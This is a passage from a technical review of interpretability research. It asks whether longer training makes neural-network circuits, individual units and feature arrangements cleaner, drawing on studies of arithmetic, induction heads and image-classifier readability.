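
If the model's estimate of $\Phi$ is slightly noisy, the model should make most of its mistakes when $\Phi$ is close to a whole number. For example, an estimate of 1.01 when the true value is 0.99 makes the digit too large by one. Wen and colleagues found this pattern in the errors, and the activations for wrong answers tended to lie between the clusters for neighbouring digits. Longer training might reduce the noise, but their results don't show whether it does because they studied a single finished model.

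### How much training length explains

Nikankin and colleagues checked whether the way Pythia-6.9B does arithmetic changed during training. They examined the model every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 (about 48 billion tokens), the first checkpoint that was good at arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000. The final set of rule-following neurons appeared gradually. On average across checkpoints, neurons that followed the same rules in the final model accounted for 79% of the total contribution of rule-following neurons. At every checkpoint, switching off 25 of the relevant neurons in each layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

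This looks unlike what happened in the addition network, where a general circuit replaced memorised answers. But we'd expect some of the gradual increase anyway, since later checkpoints resemble the final model more closely in most respects. Pythia-6.9B's training also stopped at about 43 tokens per parameter, so its checkpoints can't show whether a tidier mechanism would have formed with more training.

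Llama 3.1 8B trained on roughly fifty times as much text as Pythia and adds much more accurately, but its mechanism is not obviously closer to the toy one. The helix for the sum had a weaker causal effect in Llama than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's different MLP design is the reason. The training data also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive about the effect of more training.

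Long training on arithmetic alone doesn't reliably produce the toy mechanism either. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL's architecture from random weights on their addition task until it converged. It reached only 94.44% accuracy and showed no periodic features, and many of its errors were off by one. GPT-2-small reached 53.95% when trained from random weights, but 100% with all five random seeds when it was given fixed number embeddings from the pretrained model. Here, pretraining on general text supplied periodic structure that training on addition to convergence had not produced.

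Fu and colleagues found that the form of the task matters more than the number of repetitions. They trained transformers with 300 million parameters on two kinds of addition, using two optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight updates).

In the first, every number and answer was a single token. The models trained on about 500,000 sums, seeing each one roughly 1,000 times, but the structure of their embeddings still varied with the seed and the optimiser. With AdamW, one seed grokked and the other never generalised.

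In the second, numbers had up to nine digits, which the tokenizer splits into groups of three. Each group of the answer is the sum of two groups and a carry, modulo 1,000, so long addition contains modular addition. These models consistently learned features from which a probe could read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When Fu and colleagues used base 15, the clearest remainders were modulo 3, 5 and 15.

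Training length probably affects how precise the features are. In Fu and colleagues' models trained on ordinary text, the periodic features and the probe's accuracy both increased smoothly, with no sudden transition like grokking. After 10 billion tokens, the probe for remainders modulo 5 scored 63.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Existing pretrained models with as few as 124 million parameters scored close to 100, so small size doesn't explain the lower score. Shorter training might, although the existing models were also trained on different data.

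Undertraining could therefore leave a language model with noisier features and more mistakes without changing the kind of method it uses. The path that estimates the sum's rough size isn't evidence of an unfinished circuit, because ordinary addition requires some way to track size.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A fair test would compare networks on the same task, with the same numbers and tokenizer. A suitable toy model for ordinary addition already exists. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a transformer trained only to add multi-digit numbers. The researchers fully verified its algorithm, then placed the model inside a larger untrained network, which reused much of the addition circuit when it learned to subtract as well.

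Researchers could train some small networks like this one until their circuits stopped changing, and train otherwise identical networks for less time. They could also train a series of language models on increasing amounts of text, each with a complete learning rate decay. In every network, they would measure how many neurons it takes to preserve, say, 90% of the accuracy on addition, and how much of the answer's logit comes from periodic features versus estimates of size.

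If undertraining explains the messiness, the small networks whose training was stopped early should resemble the language models, and the language models should need fewer neurons with more training. If the task explains it, even the fully converged small networks should have separate paths for size and last digit, and more training should make the language models' paths more accurate without replacing them.

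A third possibility is that addition is messy in a language model because it shares its weights with thousands of other skills. Researchers could check this by training another set of small networks on the same sums mixed with ordinary text. If addition in these networks were still messy after their circuits had stopped changing, the cause would be the shared weights and not the length of training.

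Including sums modulo 113 in a language model's pretraining text would allow an even closer comparison with the original toy network. The model might learn circles with the toy network's frequencies, or it might add in base ten and subtract 113 when the sum is 113 or more. Llama's method for adding months suggests the second.

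## Do circuits stay the same as training goes on?

For simple tasks, a language model seems to learn a method early in training and keep it, even though the components that carry it out change. The evidence comes mostly from small models and one task. The mechanisms behind harder abilities are less stable. Some attention heads change function partway through training, and in one toy setting a whole mechanism gradually disappeared when training continued long enough.

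### Simple circuits form early

Nikankin and colleagues' work on arithmetic neurons in Pythia-6.9B covered one skill in one model. Tigges and colleagues tested more broadly, following the circuits for four tasks through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

- **Indirect object.** The model should complete the earlier sentence about John and Mary with "Mary".
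- **Gendered pronoun.** After "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't", it should prefer "he" to "she".
- **Greater-than.** After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", it should prefer two digits above 32.
- **Subject-verb agreement.** After "The keys on the cabinet", it should prefer "are" to "is".

At each checkpoint, they used gradients to estimate how much the model's answer would change if a given connection carried activations from a sentence with a different answer. They then added connections to the circuit, highest-scoring first, until it recovered at least 80% of the model's performance. Estimating with gradients is much faster than testing every connection separately, but it is less accurate, and different scoring methods can select quite different components.

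Two of the tasks use induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. If a story mentions "Marta Okafor" and later says "Marta", an induction head raises the probability of "Okafor". The induction head works together with a head in an earlier layer.

1. A previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about it forward. The position of "Okafor" now holds a record that "Marta" came just before.
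2. At the second "Marta", the induction head searches for a position whose record matches the current token, and finds "Okafor".
3. The induction head copies "Okafor" to the output.

Induction heads tend to form abruptly. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) attributes this to three interacting subcircuits, each of little use until the others work. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studied a small model whose behaviour could be described by 19 numbers. Three of them grew much larger than the rest during training, and together they make up an induction head. When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the head formed in almost the same way, and slightly sooner.

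Induction heads are one toy-model finding that has carried over well. Researchers first identified them in very small transformers. In most of the Pythia models that Tigges and colleagues studied, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and the ability to do the greater-than task followed immediately. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name in the John and Mary sentence, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, at similar points across model sizes. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, also found induction heads at around step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens) in all seven Pythia models they followed, which had up to 6.9 billion parameters.

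Two billion tokens is about 29 tokens per parameter for the 70-million-parameter model, which is above the compute-optimal ratio of 20. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, it is 0.7 tokens per parameter, under 4% of that ratio. The heads appeared at about the same time in both models, so their formation seems to depend on how many tokens a model has seen rather than on how close it is to convergence.

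That is an inference from the token counts, and it depends on how we measure closeness to convergence. Huang and colleagues' formula puts the small model roughly 0.3 nats above its floor after 2 billion tokens, and the large one roughly 0.6. The corrected version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives about 0.8 nats for both, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations. All the Pythia models also used the same batch size, so the number of gradient steps could matter instead of the number of tokens. But by either formula, the models were far from convergence when these heads formed.

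Tigges and colleagues suggest that how often a pattern appears in the training data determines when a model learns it. All the Pythia models trained on the same dataset, so each pattern appeared equally often for all of them. This would explain why the larger models had little advantage. On the indirect-object task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned at a pace closer to that of the 160-million-parameter model.

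### The same method in different heads

Some heads changed roles after their circuit had formed. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which raises the probability of the next item in a sequence ("Friday" after "Thursday"), lost this behaviour towards the end of training, while another head took on more of it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed fairly stable throughout.

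To find out whether the method had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out the three steps the indirect-object circuit follows at the end of training.

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has already occurred. In the larger models, duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token, help with this.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use that information to steer later heads away from "John".
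3. Name-mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. Copy-suppression heads lower the probability of "John" because it has occurred more often.

The researchers then measured how much each step mattered at earlier checkpoints. To test the second step, for example, they disrupted the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name-movers and compared the damage with that from disrupting all the earlier heads that could influence the name-movers. A score of 100% would mean the S-inhibition heads accounted for the whole effect. Scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads. The scores changed little after the circuit formed, even when individual heads swapped roles.

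This is good evidence that the model kept using the same method, but it doesn't show that the model used no other method. Tigges and colleagues derived the three steps from the finished model, as Nanda and colleagues did with their measures for the addition network. With a score of 50%, other heads could also be contributing in a different way. Tigges and colleagues applied the measures only to checkpoints that already had every type of head, so the results describe what happened after the circuit formed.

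The circuits' components changed more than their method did. Tigges and colleagues compared circuits using Jaccard similarity, the number of components found in both circuits divided by the number found in either. If two circuits have four components each and share two, their similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. Circuits tended to become more like the final circuit as training went on, and were more stable in larger models. But the gendered-pronoun circuit changed significantly late in training.

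Tigges and colleagues found that circuit size in language models sometimes stayed steady during training and sometimes fluctuated considerably, with no clear link to the model or task. They did not find the late shrinkage we might expect if language models went through a cleanup phase like the addition network's. Larger models did have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. This could be an effect of undertraining, since the 2.8-billion-parameter model finished with only 107 tokens per parameter, compared with about 4,300 for the smallest. It could also be because larger models have more components that can form a circuit, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

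These results may not extend to harder tasks. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models could learn, and they warn that harder ones may allow a wider range of methods. Their analysis treats whole attention heads and MLPs as the components of a circuit, so it could miss changes inside an MLP. They also describe circuits from early checkpoints, where the model does a task badly, as "generally not meaningful". This makes it hard to compare half-formed circuits with finished ones, which we would need to do to address the worry about undertrained models.

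### What counts as the same circuit

Whether the indirect-object circuit "stayed the same" depends on which of its properties we compare. Trott's five points of comparison were meant for different models, but they work equally well for two checkpoints of one model.

| Respect | What would have to match | Evidence from the Pythia models |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Components do the same job | Mostly yes, after the circuit has formed |
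| Position | The job is done in the same place | Often no, because heads swap roles |
| Development | The circuit appears at the same point in training | Yes across model sizes, for simple components |
| Relation | Components influence one another in the same way | Largely yes, for the indirect-object circuit |
| Configuration | The weights or activations have the same geometry | Not measured in these studies |

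Trott argues that two circuits need only match in function to count as doing the same thing. Matches in other respects make the similarity more convincing. We have little reason to expect an exact match in position, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Two networks could compute exactly the same thing even if the third head in one were the fifth in the other.

Trott studied heads that attend to the immediately preceding token and found that they developed similarly across models, although the layer in which they appeared varied considerably. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in how strongly each model's best head attended to the preceding token. The average correlation between two models' curves was 0.99 for models of the same size with different seeds, and 0.95 for models of different sizes.

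In larger models, attention to the preceding token appeared slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. Trott measured only where the heads attended, not whether the model used what they copied. He deliberately chose an especially simple behaviour, because if findings did not generalise across seeds even here, they would be unlikely to do so for more complicated circuits.

Automated tools might let researchers search for the circuit again in every new model instead of generalising from one model to another, but Trott argues that researchers would still need a theory of which models resemble each other and a vocabulary for describing the results. Also, if the search method works less well on some checkpoints, repeating the search won't reveal the error.

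### Longer runs on newer models

The largest Pythia model in Tigges and colleagues' circuit search trained on about five times the compute-optimal number of tokens. Newer open models let researchers track circuits over much longer training. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked induction heads in Pythia 1B and two OLMo models, whose developers also publish checkpoints. OLMo 1B trained on 3 trillion tokens, or about 3,000 per parameter. The mixture-of-experts model OLMoE trained on 5.1 trillion tokens, or about 5,000 per active parameter and 730 per total parameter.

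In all three models, induction heads appeared within roughly the first 2% of training and remained few in number, but the set of heads changed as training went on. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the correct token at least 50 times as strongly as to other positions on average. By this test, the first and final induction circuits had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.29 to 0.33. In OLMo 1B, this was because new heads joined the original one, but in the other two models some of the strongest early heads also dropped out. One head in OLMoE fell from 165 times to 3 times on this measure.

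Whether these heads still mattered later depended on how they changed. Some became attention sinks, which direct most of their attention to the first token whatever the text contains. When Xu switched off three such heads in Pythia 1B at the checkpoint where the circuit first appeared, accuracy on a test of repeated random tokens fell by 10.2 percentage points. Switching off the same heads at the end of training had no detectable effect.

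In OLMoE, one early induction head later became a duplicate-token head, which finds the earlier copy of a token. It no longer passed the test for induction, but switching it off still lowered the model's score by 3.1 points on a test where the full model scored only 4–5% by that stage. Finding the earlier copy is part of induction, so the head probably took on a different job in the same circuit. A researcher who looked only for heads with the standard induction pattern would have missed it.

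Attention as a whole also changed well after the induction circuit formed. In OLMo 1B, the share of heads that acted as attention sinks jumped from 7% at 117 billion tokens to 70% at 264 billion. By 117 billion tokens, the model had already trained on roughly five times the compute-optimal number of tokens for its size. Xu had only one training run for each model, so the heads that changed roles, and perhaps the sharpness of the jump, could differ with another seed.

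*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examined ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, which was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and found less stability than the Pythia results might suggest. Li and Subramani took the highest-scoring 10% of components as the circuit for each example of a task, then measured how much of each circuit consisted of components that appeared in at least 95% of the examples' circuits. This share was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task, and then fell. For most of the main training run, it was below 26% on every task. It should have risen with training if the model were moving towards one algorithm per task.

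The decline is hard to interpret because the model's accuracy on most of the tasks was close to chance until near the end, so the circuits may not have described a working ability. The indirect-object task is the clearest case. From 9 billion tokens until the end of the main run, switching off its circuit lowered accuracy more than switching off the same number of random components did, by a margin of 50–70% of the model's normal accuracy.

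That changed in the final stage of training, when the developers used about 51 billion tokens of selected data and decayed the learning rate. Afterwards, the difference was only 9–13%, so a stage with about 1% of the tokens changed this measure more than the trillions of tokens before it. The model may have switched to another method, or spread the same method over more components so that losing some mattered less. The data and the learning rate changed together, so we can't tell which was responsible. Evidence that a circuit was stable during the main run therefore does not show that it survived the last stage.

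Circuits for harder tasks also depend more on model size. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) compared checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on a task that requires inferring an item's label from examples in the prompt. The parts of the circuit appeared in a fixed order.

| Part of the circuit | 1-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
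| Copying a label that occurs repeatedly | Present at 21 billion tokens, the first checkpoint | Present at 42 billion, the first checkpoint |
| Withholding a label when none is repeated | Between 315 and 839 billion | Largely present at 42 billion |
| Finding a label by the item's class | Never, up to 4 trillion | By 630 billion |

The rule that circuits form after a certain number of tokens, regardless of model size, therefore seems to hold only for simple components. The smaller model still lacked the last part of the circuit after about 4,000 training tokens per parameter, while the larger one had it at 90. More training did not make up for the difference in size within this run, so a small model trained to convergence may lack mechanisms that an undertrained larger one has.

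### When one mechanism replaces another

The same ability can come to depend on different heads as training continues. Language models can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call few-shot or in-context learning. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a model may answer "late". Early work on small models suggested that induction heads were mainly responsible for this ability. Yin and Steinhardt compared these with function-vector heads, whose output represents the demonstrated task (here, giving the opposite).

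To identify these heads, they gave a model prompts with shuffled answers, so the examples no longer showed a consistent task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts. If this made the right answer more likely, the head carried information about the task.

Function-vector heads appeared much later than induction heads, at around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens. Many had started out as induction heads, and their induction scores rose early and then fell as their function-vector scores increased. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function-vector head turn into an induction head.

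The change matters because the two kinds of head affect few-shot accuracy differently in the larger finished models. Yin and Steinhardt switched off the strongest heads of each kind in 12 models, excluding any that also ranked highly as the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, switching off induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as switching off random heads, while switching off function-vector heads hurt it substantially. In the smallest model (70 million parameters), the two kinds had similar effects.

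So the explanation from small models did not carry over to few-shot learning in larger ones. Part of the reason is that the early work measured something else, namely how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads do matter more for this in most of the larger models. One explanation seemed to cover both abilities because both were called "in-context learning".

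Yin and Steinhardt offer two interpretations of the heads that change from induction heads to function-vector heads. Induction may be a stepping stone that the model stops using once the more effective mechanism has formed. Alternatively, these heads may combine induction with something else, which would lower their induction scores even though they still perform induction. The first interpretation doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never showed much induction. The second doesn't easily explain why function-vector heads with low induction scores matter so much. Removing the induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form would help decide between them.

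Function-vector scores were still rising when the Pythia runs ended, so the mechanism behind this ability was still developing. Someone who studied a checkpoint between steps 1,000 and 16,000 could have described its induction heads correctly and still been wrong about how the finished model learns from examples.

More training can also remove a mechanism. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained eight labelled images and one unlabelled image. Some of the eight showed the same character as the unlabelled one, so the model could copy the label from the prompt. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could also memorise the labels in its weights.

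To see which method a model used, Singh and colleagues gave it prompts with randomly labeled characters. Only a model that read the labels from the prompt could do better than the 50% expected by chance. Accuracy on this test rose early in training and later fell, while the training loss continued to decrease. An earlier study with the same set-up stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked. The decline became clear only when Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps.

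They call this the opposite of grokking, because memorisation replaced the more flexible method. As in grokking, weight decay, which penalises large weights, made a large difference. With a moderate amount of it, in-context learning lasted for as long as they trained, which suggests that it needed smaller weights than memorising the labels did. When they applied weight decay only to the attention layers, in-context learning still faded, but applying it to the MLPs helped preserve in-context learning. Other research suggests that MLPs store much of what a model memorises, so this fits the idea that the two mechanisms were competing.

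Several properties of language should delay this fading. In-context learning faded more slowly when there were more kinds of character, and it peaked later and faded slowly when some kinds were much more common than others, as words are. Singh and colleagues did not test large language models, but they suggest that these properties may explain why nobody had reported the fading in one. The only reliable way they found to keep both mechanisms in the same model was to stop training at the right time. In this setting, a researcher who studied only a converged network could have missed in-context learning, even though it was present earlier in training.

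Large models show something similar in their behaviour, although not a steady decline. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested checkpoints of four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One test reversed the labels in the examples, for instance by labelling a positive review negative. During training, the models moved back and forth between following the examples and falling back on memorised patterns, while their scores on common benchmarks stayed stable. A checkpoint of OLMo 3 32B at 4.5 trillion tokens generalised better than one at 4.9 trillion. These tests measured only the models' answers, so the shifts could come from two competing circuits that take turns to dominate, as in Singh and colleagues' account, or from small changes in one circuit that change the answer. Tracing the circuits at those two checkpoints would be a good way to find out.

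## Do individual units become easier to understand with longer training?

In image classifiers, units become much easier to understand at the very start of training. After that, by most measurements, they get slightly harder to understand or stay about the same. There is much less evidence about language models.

A unit is a single neuron or, in a convolutional network, a single channel. A channel is the map of one small filter's responses as it slides across an image. Researchers who study readability test whether a person could work out what a single unit responds to. This is narrower than testing whether a circuit is clear, but it can be measured for every unit at every checkpoint.

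### Matching units to a list of concepts

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) scored units against images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole scenes.

1. For each unit, they highlighted the places in the images where its activation was in its top 0.5%.
2. They compared the highlighted area $M$ with the area $L$ marked for each concept, using the overlap divided by the combined area:

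$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

3. If the best match scored above 0.04, they called the unit a detector for that concept. A layer's score was the number of different concepts its units detected.

The threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass if about 8% of each overlaps with the other. But stricter and looser thresholds produced the same ranking of networks. Human raters also accepted 71% of the labels for the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people.

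Bau and colleagues' main network was AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. The standard run was 300,000 steps, about 32 passes over 2.4 million images. They continued it to 2.4 million steps, about 256 passes. Detectors for objects and parts of objects began to appear around step 10,000, after roughly one pass. They plotted the number of detectors over the whole run but drew no conclusion about the extra training.

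Zhou, Bau and colleagues followed individual units in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the work. One unit detected roads and later cars, and another changed from detecting roads to detecting aeroplanes. When they continued training an object-classification network on scenes, only 54% of the units in the last convolutional layer kept the same concept. A correct label for a unit can therefore become wrong with further training, even if the network as a whole stays equally easy to interpret.

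Readability scores need careful interpretation because units can become less readable even if the network represents the same information and performs equally well. In another experiment, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of a layer with random mixtures of those units, using a rotation, which loses no information. The number of concepts detected fell by 80%, although a network can undo the rotation in its next layer and classify images exactly as well as before. Something similar may happen during ordinary training. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations, raised AlexNet's accuracy slightly but made its units much less readable. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate its features away from individual units.

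### Matching units to images

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) scores units without relying on a list of concepts. It automates a test originally designed for people, in which participants see images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then decide which of two new images activates it more. People who can do this reliably have probably understood what the unit responds to.

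The automated version replaces the person with a model that estimates how similar two images look. Let $\Delta(q)$ be the average similarity of a new image $q$ to the strongly activating examples, minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big),$$

where $q^+$ is the new image that activates the unit more, $q^-$ is the other one, $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to human results. The unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 such choices, and 0.5 is what guessing would give.

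The score's correlation with human results on individual units was 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. It also predicted which untested units people would find easiest and hardest.

Zimmermann and colleagues then trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, for 100 epochs on ImageNet (a dataset of about 1.2 million labelled images) and scored how easy its units were to understand after every epoch. The average score was above chance even before training, when many units responded mainly to colour. It rose to about 0.93 after the first epoch, mostly because of the later layers, then declined for the rest of the run while accuracy improved.

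They suggest that the network first learns simple features that people recognise easily, such as patches of blue, which make a fish more likely, and later replaces them with complex features that are more useful for classification but harder to recognise. They did not test this explanation directly, although the units whose scores fell most seemed to fit it. The curve comes from one training run.

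The same pattern appeared across 835 finished image models, where those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have less readable units. The correlation was about −0.5, so accuracy accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in readability.

### A small effect with conflicting signs

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also uses a model that compares images, but scores three properties separately.

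- **Clarity** is the average similarity between the images that activate a unit most.
- **Polysemanticity** is the extent to which those images fall into two dissimilar groups, as they would if the unit responded to both cats and cars.
- **Redundancy** is how closely each unit's concept matches that of the most similar other unit, averaged over all units.

The study trained several networks on a small subset of ImageNet for 400 epochs. The table gives the first and last scores, in percent, for the three networks with results for the whole run.

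| Network | Clarity, epoch 39 → 399 | Polysemanticity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 45.7 → 43.3 | 91.5 → 92.2 | 85.3 → 82.4 |
| VGG-13 | 42.2 → 42.7 | 83.1 → 82.9 | 82.8 → 81.3 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 36.4 → 33.8 | 84.1 → 85.0 | 82.0 → 76.7 |

Redundancy fell in all three networks, while clarity fell in two and barely changed in the third. Learning rate decay did not cause the drop in clarity in VGG-13 with batch normalisation, because the rate stayed constant until epoch 300 and clarity had already reached its lowest point by then.

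Training for longer is a poor way to make units more readable, because it changes clarity much less than other training choices can. Adding a penalty on activations, which makes fewer neurons active at once, raised clarity by 9 to 15 percentage points in the four networks tested. Training ten times as long changed it by less than 3 points.

The same study also reports the opposite effect. It compared two versions of ResNet50 trained on all of ImageNet, and the more extensively trained version had clearer units. For example, the less trained network had a unit for mop-like textures, which it used to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a mop-like coat. The more extensively trained network had a unit specifically for the dog.

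The researchers suggest that the networks in the 400-epoch experiment overfitted their small dataset, learning details of the training images that don't generalise. This may be part of the explanation. But Zimmermann and colleagues used all of ImageNet, and the decline they found began after the first epoch, when the network had seen each image only about once, so overfitting is unlikely to have caused it.

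The layers each study measured probably matter too. The SemanticLens scores come from the layer just before the output, where a unit that becomes specific to one breed of dog will have very similar images among those that activate it most. Zimmermann and colleagues averaged over all layers except the first and last, so their score depends mostly on layers that detect intermediate features. Longer training could make units near the output clearer and those in the middle less clear. The comparison of the two ResNet50s is also weak evidence about the effect of training length alone, because "more extensively trained" could cover other changes to the recipe.

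All of these scores can also penalise a unit for representing an abstract concept. A unit for "things people sit on" would respond to chairs, saddles and tree stumps. People could easily understand that description, but the unit would score low on clarity because the images look different. In Network Dissection, it would count as interpretable only if the concept was on the list. If training replaces simple concepts with abstract ones, scores based on visual similarity will fall even if a patient researcher could still explain every unit.

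The addition network is an extreme case. Most of its neurons follow a simple formula in one frequency, but the pairs of numbers that most activate a neuron would look arbitrary to someone who didn't know to look for frequencies. So the cleanup phase, which made the network's algorithm clearer, might not have improved a readability score based on such examples at all.

### The conjectured dip

An older idea is that models should become harder to understand and later easier again as they get stronger. Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), based on conversations with Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI. In this view, very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. Still stronger models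 can express the right concepts, so they become clearer, until at around human-level performance they start to use concepts that are precise but alien to people. Olah called the post a "pretty accurate description" of his views at the time.

The evidence for the curve was informal. In a later discussion, *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, Olah said it came from a talk in about 2017 and expressed a vague intuition. For recognising handwritten digits, a network with no hidden layer is easy to understand, while one with a single hidden layer is very hard. AlexNet is noticeably easier to understand than the single-hidden-layer network, and InceptionV1, a stronger image classifier, is easier still. Olah listed several other possible explanations, including less overfitting on harder datasets, less superposition in later models, and peculiarities of vision.

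Daniel Filan objected, in a review of Hubinger's post, that a unit can appear to represent a familiar concept without doing so. When researchers search widely enough for images that activate a neuron as strongly as possible, they find images that don't look like anything. Filan took this as a sign that we don't really know what the neurons represent.

Later measurements give the conjecture little support. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested people's understanding of units in nine models and found no significant effect of model size, architecture, training method or dataset size. This result is compatible with the negative correlation across 835 models, because with only nine models a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and one of 0.5 could easily go undetected.

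GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, was the most readable model in the larger ranking, which fits Olah's observation that it was unusually clear. But later, more accurate classifiers tended to be less readable, so the improvement from AlexNet to InceptionV1 did not continue. The decline could be the last part of Olah's curve, where concepts become alien. It could equally be a gradual move from simple to complex features, with no earlier dip in readability.

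Whether one network counts as more interpretable than another also depends on the measure, so a comparison means little without specifying it. Bau and colleagues ranked networks by the number of concepts detected, which put ResNet first, VGG second, and GoogLeNet ahead only of AlexNet. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues divided by the number of units in the layer, VGG came first.

The conjecture is about models of different strengths, so applying it to training length means treating an early checkpoint as a weak model and predicting that more training would take it out of the dip. Olah's original explanation does not apply directly here, because a half-trained network has the same capacity as the finished one. The curve for ResNet-50 also has the opposite shape, with a sharp rise followed by a decline.

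### Language models

Neel Nanda, who led the work on the addition network, doubts that the dip exists in language models. In the discussion of Olah's curve, he pointed out that one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, while tiny image models are very hard to interpret. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) sampled 1,000 random neurons from language models of each size and found, consistent with Nanda's point, that a neuron's highest-scoring feature stood out less from its other features in larger models. Both observations are about model size, so they don't show what happens when a given model trains for longer.

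*TopK Language Models* (2025) follows neurons through training in a modified transformer, in which some layers keep only the strongest activations and set the rest to zero. It measures each neuron's entropy, which is low if the neuron responds to only a few kinds of token. The lowest entropies fell during training, so the most specialised neurons became even more specialised. One neuron gradually came to respond to the word "work". This is the opposite of the decline in ResNet-50, but it concerns only the most specialised neurons in a model designed to have sparse activations. Typical neurons in a standard language model might behave differently.

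Chess is a better test of readability because the position on the board is known exactly. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, trained small language models on written records of chess games. For each property of the board, such as whether a knight is on a certain square, they found the neuron whose activity best indicated it. They scored that neuron from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fewer misses and false alarms, then averaged the scores over all the properties. This average, called coverage, does not depend on whether the positions look alike.

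Architecture made a large difference to coverage. A standard model scored 0.36, and a mixture-of-experts model using the same number of parameters per token scored 0.42. In a separate test, a model with very wide MLP layers scored 0.53, compared with 0.45 for a sparse autoencoder on a narrower model. Yang and colleagues attribute these gains to width and sparse activations, which let each feature have its own neuron.

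The evidence on sparsity is less consistent than the evidence on width. Forcing activations to be sparser usually raised coverage, but in the main comparison a standard model with a sparser activation function scored 0.31, below the ordinary version. In vision models, *Scale Alone* found no meaningful relationship between how sparsely a unit activates and how well people understand it.

Training length could also have affected the chess results. Each model in the main comparison trained for 60,000 steps, but the paper's own design, which scored 0.43, started from the weights of an already trained dense model. Some of its small advantage over the other mixture-of-experts model might come from that earlier training.

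To measure the effect of training length in language models, researchers have to separate it from the effect of size. At a fixed compute budget, a larger model trains on fewer tokens, so a trend in readability against compute reflects both effects. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) fits its interpretability measures to parameters and tokens jointly. Its models have a built-in module for representing concepts, but the same analysis would work for the neurons of ordinary language models. Researchers could also use chess models to check whether extra tokens raise coverage at a fixed size, without having to decide whether more abstract concepts are less readable.

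## Does the arrangement of features depend on how long a model was trained?

Some aspects of the arrangement depend on training length much more than others. In the few language models that researchers have followed through training, the overall shape of the activations changed most abruptly in the first half per cent of the run, but the directions of individual features kept moving long after that. The regular shapes known from toy models require features that are all alike and a solution close to the lowest possible loss, and long training doesn't guarantee that a network finds such a solution.

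### Five features in two dimensions

Superposition is one reason why single units can be hard to understand, and the standard account of it comes from a toy model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of $n$ feature values into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then recover the list. The network computes

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

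Here $x$ is the list of feature values, $x'$ is the network's reconstruction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$, and the bias $b$ shifts each output up or down. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error, weighted by how important each feature is:

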